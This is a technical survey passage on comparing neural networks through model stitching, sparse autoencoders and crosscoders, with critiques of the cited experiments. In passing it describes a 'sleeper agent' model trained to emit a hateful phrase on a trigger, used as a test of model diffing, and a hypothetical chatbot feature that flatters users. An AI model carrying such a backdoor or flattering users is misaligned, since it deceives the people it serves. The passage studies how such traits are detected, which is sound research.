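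Later-layer matching is a compromise. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) averages the relative error at the stitch and at every later layer up to the next-to-last. A simpler version matches only the final features, just before the prediction head. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to stitch DINOv2, trained on images alone, into SigLIP2, trained on images and text. Both models have 24 layers. With the stitch at layer 2, accuracy at classifying satellite images was 25.1% after task training, 49.4% after direct matching and 51.4% after matching the final features. Direct matching may fall short because tiny errors at the stitch grow through the remaining layers, as they did when SigLIP2 was stitched into DINOv2.

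A high penalty may only mean that the training went badly, as the 25.1% result illustrates. When Mai and colleagues first matched the final features and then trained the same stitch on the task, it reached 51.7%. The representations were compatible enough, but task training from a random start had not found the solution. This weakens Balogh and Jelasity's suggestion that task training can still show that two representations are *not* compatible because nothing restricts it from finding a stitch that works.

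### How a stitch succeeds without shared information

Suppose a source network classifies images by their background colour, while the target classifies digits by their shape. The source's activation is (1, 1) for a red background and (1, −1) for a green one. The target's activation is (4, 0) for a 0 and (0, 4) for a 1. If every 0 in the data is red and every 1 is green, the stitch

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

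sends red to (4, 0) and green to (0, 4), and the stitched network classifies every image correctly. The stitch has become a dictionary from colours to digits. It would get every green 0 wrong, but the data contain none.

The same holds for more classes. If the source's mean activations for ten classes are linearly independent, some linear map sends them to any ten points, including ten that the target classifies correctly. The stitched network will then be accurate as long as each class forms a tight cluster around its mean, regardless of what the source used to form the clusters.

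Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with a version of the MNIST handwritten digits that gives each digit its own background colour. They trained ResNet-18 networks on variants of the data so that each relied on a known cue. For example, one learned only shape because its training images had random colours, while another learned only colour because it was trained on coloured patches with no digit. Following the procedure of Bansal and colleagues, they stitched the networks into the shape network at five points and trained the stitches on the original images, where colour and shape agree. At every point, every network stitched in gave higher accuracy than the shape network had on its own.

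Smith and colleagues ruled out the possibility that a colour network still passes on some information about shape without using it. They trained and tested a stitch on the coloured patches alone, with a network trained on greyscale digits as the target. These images contain no digits, but the stitched network named the colours with 100% accuracy at all five points, using outputs that had stood for digits.

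They then repeated the test without the source network. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to make 6,000 samples around each. These samples also stitched successfully into the shape network. Accuracy fell when they increased the noise so that the clusters overlapped, which supports the cluster explanation.

Larger networks (ResNet-50) gave more mixed results. Here the stitch learns to classify the source's data using the target's outputs. The last column gives the accuracy the stitch must exceed, which is the target's accuracy on its own task, except in the second row, where it is the target's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

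| Source | Target | Stitched accuracy, earliest to latest of six points | Accuracy to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | ImageNet classifier | 5%, 4%, 97%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet classifier (relies on texture) | Classifier trained on images with misleading texture (relies on shape) | 58%, 59%, 62%, 65%, 70%, 74% | 60% |
| The same shape classifier | ImageNet classifier | 11%, 11%, 18%, 30%, 45%, 49% | 76% |
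| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | Birdsong classifier, ten species | 15%, 19%, 25%, 46%, 76%, 88% | 78% |

Stitching does not always work. Smith and colleagues think the shape classifier failed as a source because it is a weak model that separates its classes poorly. They also note that longer training might have kept the earliest stitches from producing noise.

In another experiment, a digit network was cut in two and rejoined with a stitch trained on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitch learned this task too, especially at the later layers. The network's activations for a 7 and an 8 must differ for it to tell them apart, yet the stitch turned the activations for a 7 into those for an 8.

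These experiments show that stitchability doesn't imply that two networks contain the same information. A small penalty shows that the source separates the classes and that the stitch can map each one to a representation the target can classify. Unlike ordinary stitching comparisons, the tests with patches, noise and birdsong change the task, but the inference also failed in the first experiment, which followed the usual procedure. Smith and colleagues add that successful stitching is therefore poor evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, although Huh and colleagues rely mainly on other evidence.

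### Stricter tests

Direct matching trains the stitch to reproduce B's real activations, which avoids abnormal activations but doesn't solve the problem of correlated cues. In the example with two digits, the target's real activation for a red 0 is (4, 0), so direct matching finds the same dictionary. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed this with a network trained on CIFAR-10 images that had an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. They stitched it into a network trained on the ordinary images, and all four objectives gave high similarity at the deep layers.

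#### Testing what the source ignores

Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore propose invariance-aware stitching, which also checks whether the two networks ignore the same differences:

1. For each training image $x$, start from random noise and adjust it until A's activation at the stitch is almost the same as for $x$. Call the result $x'$.
2. Train the stitch on these new images, with B's own response to $x'$ as the target.
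3. Test on ordinary images.

In the example, the colour network gives a red 1 the same activation as a red 0, but the shape network gives the red 1 an activation of (0, 4). If the red images include as many ones as zeros, the best stitch sends red images to (2, 2), halfway between the shape network's activations for the two digits, and accuracy drops to chance.

The method doesn't work with task training because A's activation and the label are the same for $x$ and $x'$, so the stitch would learn the same thing from either. With the other three objectives, similarity between the pixel network and the ordinary network quickly fell to chance. It fell more slowly for an ordinary network with different starting weights and for one trained mostly without labels.

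Standard stitching had suggested that robust networks, which are trained to resist small malicious changes to an image, work similarly to ordinary ones. The new method showed clear differences between the two, and robust networks resembled each other more than they resembled ordinary ones.

However, a low score is hard to interpret. The adjusted images start from noise and may not look like anything recognizable, so two networks can respond differently to them and still use the same cues on real photographs. The test is probably best at exposing false matches. So far it covers only image classifiers. For transformers, output matching still relied on some cues that were absent from both networks' training data.

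#### Exchanging only the part that drives behaviour

An ordinary stitch replaces B's whole activation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only part of it. The method learns an invertible matrix for each model, a rotation times a constant, that gathers the information driving the model's behaviour into the first $k$ coordinates. It then overwrites those coordinates in B with A's. For models of equal width,

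$$h_B^{\text{new}}=\big[h_B Q_B(I-D)+h_A Q_A D\big]\,Q_B^{-1},$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the two matrices and $D$ is diagonal, with ones in the first $k$ places and zeros elsewhere. B should then behave as A would have. Training includes exchanges from A to B, from B to A, and between different inputs within each model. The reported score is that of the worst direction.

Grant tested this on small recurrent networks that read up to 20 objects and then output the same number of responses. Suppose A has counted seven objects and B has counted three. After a successful exchange, B gives seven responses. The exchange needed at least four dimensions to work well, but an ordinary stitch was nearly perfect with a matrix of rank 2. Rank 2 can be enough for a stitch because it has to produce only one workable activation for each behaviour, and because it can use parts of A's activation that don't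 affect A's behaviour.

The method also revealed a difference that similarity scores didn't show. CKA and RSA scores were fairly high between the recurrent networks and small transformers trained on the same counting task, but exchanging activations between them mostly failed. The transformers recompute the count from the earlier tokens at each step instead of storing a running count in the activation, so overwriting the activation doesn't change the count.

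This is stronger evidence than a one-way stitch, but it only tests whether two models use interchangeable variables. Smith and colleagues asked whether the models compute those variables from the same cues. The colour network and the shape network each have some internal variable for the predicted class, and one could probably exchange it in both directions even though the networks rely on different cues.

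### Stitching to build a better vision model

Someone who wants a working combined network may not mind which cues it uses. Mai and colleagues stitched vision foundation models, large image networks pretrained for general use, and found that the combination could outperform both originals. They trained the stitch, a small network with one hidden layer, first to match the target's final features and then on the task.

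Since a trainable stitch can improve a model by itself, they also inserted the same stitch into each model alone. Accuracy on the satellite images was:

| Network | Stitch at layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with itself | 41.5% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP2 with itself | 50.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | 53.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

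The large gains at layer 6 come from an unfair comparison, because stitching either model to itself at that layer damaged it. Without a stitch, a linear classifier on the final features scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2, higher than the self-stitched controls. Self-stitching at layer 22 didn't damage the models, so the gain of about two points there is more believable. Across three classification datasets, the stitched networks beat both controls in 16 of 18 comparisons.

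The quality of the source network matters most. When CLIP, the weakest model in the study, was the source, the stitched network couldn't match a stronger target, because the target's layers can't recover details the source has already discarded. The stitched network did well when a stronger model was the source and CLIP was the target.

A stitch can also be reused across datasets. Mai and colleagues trained some stitches to match final features on 1.1 million general images. On satellite images, these scored within a point of stitches trained on the satellite images themselves, and on a set of animal photographs they did as well or better than stitches trained on those photographs.

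Stitching can save computation in systems that use two vision models at once. In a multimodal model that combined CLIP and DINOv2, sharing the first 14 layers kept 84% of the benefit of the second model for 39% of its extra computation. Sharing 22 layers kept 45% of the benefit for 4.3% of the extra computation.

### Decoding one language model through another's output head

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Secure Linear Alignment of Large Language Models*, stitched language models just before the output head. They used ridge regression to fit an affine map from the source model's final activations to the target's, then used the target's output head to choose each next token. The source model therefore does nearly all the computation.

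On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% alone and 68–69% through the heads of three other models. One of those models, a 270-million-parameter Gemma, scored only 22% alone. Llama-3-8B scored 58% alone and 48–58% through other heads. However, this is an easy test of a map because each answer is just one of four letters.

Stitched pairs had more trouble writing whole answers. Two language models graded the text from 1 to 10. The best stitched pairs of large models scored 3.9 to 4.7, about the same as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model that scored 4.0 on its own. Large models on their own scored 6.5 to 7.1.

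Similar tokenizers helped. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the share of tokens that matched when both tokenizers split the same text had a correlation of 0.90 with the quality of the text the pair produced. This fits the theorem by Roeder and colleagues, which predicts a linear relation between final activations only when two models share a set of outputs. But tokenizer overlap can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions and the scores were not. Mistral-Nemo scored 4.1 through the head of Qwen2.5-14B, while the reverse pairing scored 1.9. Source models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed even with identical tokenizers.

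#### The depth sweep

Gorbett and Jana then moved the map to earlier layers, using about 1.55 million pairs of token activations from MMLU questions:

| Where the map takes its activations | Qwen2.5-7B into Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B into Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter, half and three quarters of the way up | 0% | 0% |
| One block before the last | 67% | 0% |
| After the last block | 70% | 58% |

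Guessing letters would score 25%. The stitched models scored 0% because their output had broken down into fragments of rare words. Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility between language models appears only in the last one or two layers.

The sweep doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The paper reports that the middle-layer maps fitted the training pairs almost exactly, with a residual of about $10^{-12}$. But least squares can't normally fit 1.55 million pairs exactly with about 4,000 inputs per prediction, and the paper's loss curves for another pair of models stay well above zero. The tiny residual more likely shows that the solver worked accurately, in which case the quality of the middle-layer fits is unknown.

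It is also unclear whether the mapped activations went through the target's remaining blocks or straight to its output head. If they went straight to the head, the failure is unsurprising, because even a model's own middle-layer activations often decode to nonsense when they skip the remaining blocks. Running the target's own middle-layer activations along the same route would show whether the map was at fault.

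Chen and colleagues found affine maps between the middle layers of models within the Pythia and GPT-2 families that were good enough to transfer features. Because each pair shared a family and a tokenizer, this doesn't contradict the result for Qwen and Llama, but it does show that alignment isn't always limited to the last layers. Between families, the MATCHA maps of Sudakov and colleagues could match prompts and transfer probes, which is less demanding than generating text. It remains unknown whether an affine map can connect one family's middle layers to another's and still produce fluent text.

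### Controls

Stitching from an untrained source network shows how much the stitch and the target can achieve by themselves. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for untrained sources, especially at deep layers. However, this control doesn't detect the failure that Smith and colleagues found, because an untrained network doesn't sort its inputs into classes. Using clustered noise as the source does detect it. In Smith and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, this noise stitched almost perfectly from the third of the six stitching points onwards, so a good result at those points is very weak evidence of shared information.

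An identity stitch, which connects a layer to itself, is a fairer baseline than the unmodified target network. Smith and colleagues found that stitching a network to itself raised its accuracy, so a small improvement over the unmodified target may come from the stitch itself. If the identity stitch lowers accuracy instead, as it did for the vision models at layer 6, the stitch's training needs to be fixed before comparisons are informative.

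Stitching in both directions can reveal that one model keeps information the other has lost, but it doesn't show which model is better. When Smith and colleagues swapped source and target in the coloured-digit experiments, the stitched network was more accurate than the target in both directions at some layers, and the two networks can't each be better than the other.

The capacity of the stitch needs a limit too. Bansal and colleagues found that if you fine-tune all of the target's later layers, a random source can do as well as a trained one. Even a modest increase in capacity can matter. Stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 2 scored 26.1% with a linear stitch and 51.7% with one hidden layer, so the linear result is worth reporting alongside that of any larger stitch. A tight limit doesn't guarantee shared information either, since the stitches that turned colours into digits were linear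 and Grant's needed only rank 2. To check for shared information, the test data should include inputs on which the suspected cues disagree, such as a green 0.

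## Finding shared and model-specific features with sparse autoencoders

Similarity scores and stitching treat a layer's activations as a whole. They can show that two models are alike overall, but not which concepts the models share and which only one of them represents. An important difference can also have little effect on a similarity score. If a new version of a chatbot has one extra feature that makes it flatter its users, that feature will hardly lower its CKA with the old version.

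Comparing models feature by feature can reveal such differences. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. It is attractive for safety mainly because researchers don't have to guess in advance what changed, whereas a behavioural test covers only the behaviours its designers thought of.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide the features to compare. One can train a separate SAE on each model and then match their features, or train one dictionary of features on both models together.

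### Matching features after training

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs from related language models in five steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how strongly each SAE feature activates on each token.
2. Pair each feature of one SAE with the feature of the other whose activations correlate with it most.
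3. Drop the pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, the pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and the pairs in which several features have the same partner.
4. Put the decoder directions of the remaining pairs into two matrices, with one row per pair, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
5. Shuffle the pairing and repeat step 4 to get a null baseline.

The rows are features rather than inputs, so the scores measure whether the two dictionaries arrange their features similarly. The pairing is based on activations, while the scores are computed from decoder weights, so the pairing doesn't by itself guarantee a high score.

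SVCCA between features from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. Middle layers usually matched best. Features about a single subject often matched too. In two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. For features about countries in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the values were 0.39 and 0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant.

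These results cover a minority of the features, because the filters typically left about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% for two Llama 3 models. Removing the punctuation pairs also raised the scores considerably. The null baseline shuffles only the pairs that remain after filtering, so it shows that the pairing matters among those features but doesn't measure how many features have a counterpart. Step 2 requires a shared tokenizer, so the models in the study were mostly closely related.

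### SAE features depend on the random seed

A feature without a match may reflect a real difference between the models or only chance in SAE training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the role of chance by training two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

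The Hungarian algorithm matched the features one to one by finding the pairing with the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B.

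Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the feature activations, than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. These differences may help explain why some earlier studies, which used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, found overlaps above 90%.

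Seed dependence weakens claims about differences much more than claims about similarities. If two SAEs of the same model share 30% of their features, a 30% match between SAEs of two different models is no evidence that the models differ. Counting unmatched features therefore requires a second SAE for each model, matched to the first by the same rule, to measure how many features go unmatched by chance. The positive result of Lan and colleagues largely holds despite this problem, because chance differences between SAEs should make matching harder.

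Two dictionaries can also cover the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose a model represents some property as points all around a circle, as GPT-2 does for the days of the week. One SAE might describe the circle with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can represent any point on the circle with at most two directions. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared.

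Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, higher than in the earlier study, though these SAEs were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Taken together, the unstable features still spanned much the same subspace in each SAE.

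Removing unstable features hurt the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. After brief tuning, a dictionary built from the most stable features across several seeds explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Building such a dictionary for each model before matching features would probably remove many false differences between models.

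### Universal SAEs

Training one dictionary for all the models avoids the matching step, because feature 512 is then the same feature in every model by design. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model its own encoder and decoder around a shared set of features. If $X_i$ holds model $i$'s activations, its encoder computes

$$Z=\mathrm{TopK}\big((X_i-b_i)\,W_e^{(i)}\big),$$

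where TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries in each row. Any model $j$'s decoder can then turn these feature activations into an estimate of model $j$'s own activations:

$$\hat X_j=Z\,W_d^{(j)} .$$

Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick one model $i$ at random and encode a batch of its activations.
2. Decode the result with every model's decoder.
3. Add up the errors, $\sum_j\|X_j-\hat X_j\|_F$, and update the encoder and decoder of model $i$.

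Encoding with all the models at every step would take much more memory and computing time, while training on random pairs of models converged slowly. After training, a single model's activations are enough to compute the features.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal SAE on the last layers of three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The shared features ranged from colours and curves to animal haunches and the faces in a crowd. Features common to all three models tended to be more important for reconstructing their activations. DINOv2 had more model-specific features than the other two.

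### Crosscoders and relative decoder norm

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which reads both models at once. For activations $x_A$ and $x_B$ on the same token, it computes one set of feature activations,

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_AW_e^A+x_BW_e^B+b_e\big),$$

and reconstructs each model with a separate decoder, $\hat x_m=f\,W_d^m+b_d^m$. The loss is

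$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\|x_m-\hat x_m\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big),$$

where $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are feature $i$'s decoder directions in the two models. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most features inactive.

A feature activates equally for both models, but its two decoder directions can have different lengths. If only model A represents the concept, a long $d_i^B$ would add error to B's reconstruction, so training should shrink it towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

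$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}.$$

A value near 1 suggests that the feature is specific to A, a value near 0 suggests that it is specific to B, and a value near 0.5 suggests that the models share it. Lengths of 3 for A and 1 for B give 0.75, which is halfway between shared and specific to A.

The lengths also depend on the scale of each model's activations, so the scales usually have to be matched before the lengths are compared. For models of different widths, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) divides each length by the square root of the model's width.

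Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of both the base and fine-tuned versions of Claude 3 Sonnet. The features fell into three clear groups by relative norm. Between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. The shared features mostly pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposite directions. These may represent concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious interpretation.

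### Why crosscoders get the differences wrong

A dictionary has room for far fewer features than a large model represents, and a shared feature makes better use of that room. Suppose a feature lowers the squared error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model that has it. It then lowers the total loss by 4 if both models have it, but by only 2 if one does. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a model-specific feature must therefore activate more often to be worth including, which it does by combining several unrelated concepts.

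In comparisons by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning. The same pattern appeared in simulated data when the dictionary had about as many features as the data, but not when it had many more. They addressed this by reserving a small set of features that have identical decoder directions in both models and a much lower sparsity penalty. These features represent much of what the models have in common, so the other features face less competition. When they tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when it sees a trigger, about 90% of the model-specific features related to that behaviour.

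Crosscoders can make shared concepts appear model-specific. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces two forms of this error to the L1 penalty.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak but real feature from one model. Suppose a concept has strength $c$ in a model's activation and the feature's activation is 1. The decoder length $u$ that minimises $(c-u)^2+\lambda u$ is $c-\lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets decoder lengths of 0.8 and 0, respectively. The concept then looks specific to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

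In latent decoupling, two features, one for each model, represent a shared concept and activate together. The penalty doesn't discourage this split, because it is $1+1$ both for a single shared feature with a decoder length of 1 in each model and for two separate features. Measuring the length of both directions as one long vector would lower the shared feature's penalty from 2 to $\sqrt2$, below that of two separate features, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that model-specific features then don't appear at all.

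#### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues test a supposedly chat-specific feature by checking whether its direction helps to explain the base model's activations. For feature $j$, they find the multiple $\beta$ that fits best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2
=\frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\sum_x f_j(x)^2}.$$

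They do the same for the chat model and take the ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, which is near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for one that is equally present in both models. To see which error occurred, they repeat the calculation separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A high ratio for the missed part indicates complete shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstructed part indicates latent decoupling.

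This test assumes that a shared concept points in roughly the same direction in both models. That is reasonable for a base model and its fine-tuned version, but not for models trained separately.

In a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features looked chat-specific, but most failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, and most of its chat-specific features passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, so it doesn't push a weak feature's length to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two features for one concept would use up two of the limited number of activations it keeps.

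A second experiment tested whether these chat-specific features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activation, running the result through the chat model's later layers, and comparing the predictions with those of the normal chat model. Adding the half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most extreme relative norms closed 50% of the gap in KL divergence over the first nine tokens tested, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by relative norm didn't identify the important ones, but ranking them by latent scaling did.

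Even using all of the crosscoder's features closed only 78% of the gap over those first tokens and 59% over whole responses, where the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it reconstructed. A crosscoder can therefore miss important differences even when the differences it reports are real.

### Comparing models with different architectures

BatchTopK removes the errors caused by the penalty, but a shared feature still reduces the error in two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserve places for model-specific features. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B, and $I_S$ for both. Leaving out constant offsets and a term that revives inactive features, the loss is

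$$\mathcal L=\Big\|x_A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|x_B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^B\Big\|^2 .$$

Features in $I_A$ neither read from nor write to model B, so a concept that only model A has doesn't need to compete with shared concepts for these features.

In simulations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design found more of the model-specific concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did. The advantage was largest when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, as it probably is for real models. The design also usually produced more false positives, because the reserved places fill up even when there are too few real differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one.

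#### What the crosscoder found

They first compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. The tokenizers differ, so they grouped tokens into the shortest windows that cover the same text in both models. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen's part of the dictionary. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce propaganda, while weakening the feature led to a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending. Llama's part contained a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

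A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, revealed a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly made up the copyrighted text it was asked for instead of reproducing it. The researchers had not known about this difference beforehand, so it is the best example of what the method is for. The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature, but this is not an independent replication because that model is built on Qwen3-8B.

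Most features in the model-specific parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, then testing every interesting feature.

#### How they checked it

Their main check was whether the feature could be transferred to the other model without the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map between the two models' activations, mapped the feature's direction across, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. A language model rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The political, copyright and identity features they highlight all scored 5, the maximum.

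A high score can also mean that the map was poor, because even a feature that both models have would fail to transfer through a bad map. Maps between the middle layers of different model families are hard to fit, so the score is most useful for comparing groups of features that went through the same map. In that comparison, the dedicated design did better than an ordinary crosscoder, with more of its model-specific features scoring 5 and fewer scoring near 1. The two designs' shared features had nearly identical scores.

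They also steered at a range of strengths with the two main political features on 30 prompts. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with different seeds, but the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese ones appeared in only two. Dictionaries with smaller model-specific parts (1% and 3% of the features instead of 5%) still contained the two main features but missed some of the narrower ones. So not finding a feature in one run is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

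Calling a feature model-specific means only that the other model has no corresponding direction with the same effect on its behaviour. The other model may still have the concept. Llama, for example, can discuss the Chinese Communist Party's positions even if it has no such counterpart to Qwen's direction.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks, while a dense model uses all its weights for every token. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a small model of each type on a billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories, with equal numbers of weights active per token. They then compared the third of five layers with a BatchTopK crosscoder that included reserved shared features. It explained about 87% of the variance and gave these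 counts:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Specific to the mixture-of-experts model | 910 |
| Specific to the dense model | 3,226 |
| Shared | 18,940 |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised features. The evidence for specialisation is weak. Features specific to that model were active *more* often than shared ones, which also happens when a crosscoder packs several concepts into one feature. The team had not yet examined what any of the features respond to. The relative norms didn't form three separate groups, so the feature counts depend on the cutoffs one chooses.

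An ordinary crosscoder classified many features as shared although their decoder directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The paper took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates sharing, but the models were trained separately, so their coordinate systems are unrelated and a feature that both models have would normally point in unrelated directions. Cosine similarity between decoder directions is informative only when the models start from the same weights, as a base model and its fine-tuned version do.

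The reserved shared features make this worse by forcing the same direction on both models. That may be why the low penalty that worked for fine-tuned models gave poor results here, and why some of the remaining "shared" features pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. Those features could be correcting the forced ones by adding to one model what they subtract from the other.

### One dictionary for many models

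A crosscoder needs the activations of all its models at once, which is inconvenient for analysing only one. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trained a dictionary that can be used with one model at a time. Each of four language models with about a billion parameters has its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, all the models jointly determine which features are active, after rescaling so that large activations don't dominate. In the other half, one randomly chosen model determines them alone. The loss also rewards reconstructing each model's activations from the others' feature activations.

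The table gives the share of variance that each method explained on new text. SPARC is an earlier method that always selects features jointly during training.

| Method | Average of four models | Gemma-3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE, one model at a time | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.787 |
| SPARC, one model at a time | 0.613 | 0.251 |
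| Crosscoder, all models together | 0.574 | 0.233 |

Sharing a dictionary therefore reduces accuracy only slightly if the training is designed for sharing. The crosscoder's average is low mainly because of Gemma-3, as the crosscoder explained 68–69% for each of the other three models.

Ognev and colleagues also measured whether a feature's activations in different models rise and fall together. When the models select features jointly, a feature is active in all of them or in none, which produces a correlation even if the models have nothing in common. SPARC had the highest correlations under joint selection, but SharedSAE overtook it when each model selected its features alone. SharedSAE's correlations were then 1.8 times those of SAEs that were trained separately and matched afterwards. Training for cross-reconstruction also encourages such correlations, so they show that a common dictionary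 is possible but don't show that the models would have shared these features without it.

In all these designs, each model still has its own decoder direction for a feature. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same directions for every model. They first bring the activations of several image models to a common width with fixed random projections. A single encoder then computes feature activations $z_i$ for model $i$, and a learned gate $g$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, divides them between a shared dictionary $D^{\text{sh}}$ and a private one $D_i^{\text{pr}}$:

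$$\hat a_i=(g\odot z_i)\,D^{\text{sh}}+\big((1-g)\odot z_i\big)\,D_i^{\text{pr}} .$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction, both overall and from the shared dictionary alone. It also rewards similar activations in the shared dictionary when two models process the same image.

For DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer, the two dictionaries together explained 60% of the variance, and the shared one alone explained 54%. Zhu and Luo compare the 54% with 20% for universal SAEs and 41% for SPARC, but those two figures are for the harder task of reconstructing one model's activations from another model's feature activations. The 54% is for reconstructing each model's activations from its own feature activations.

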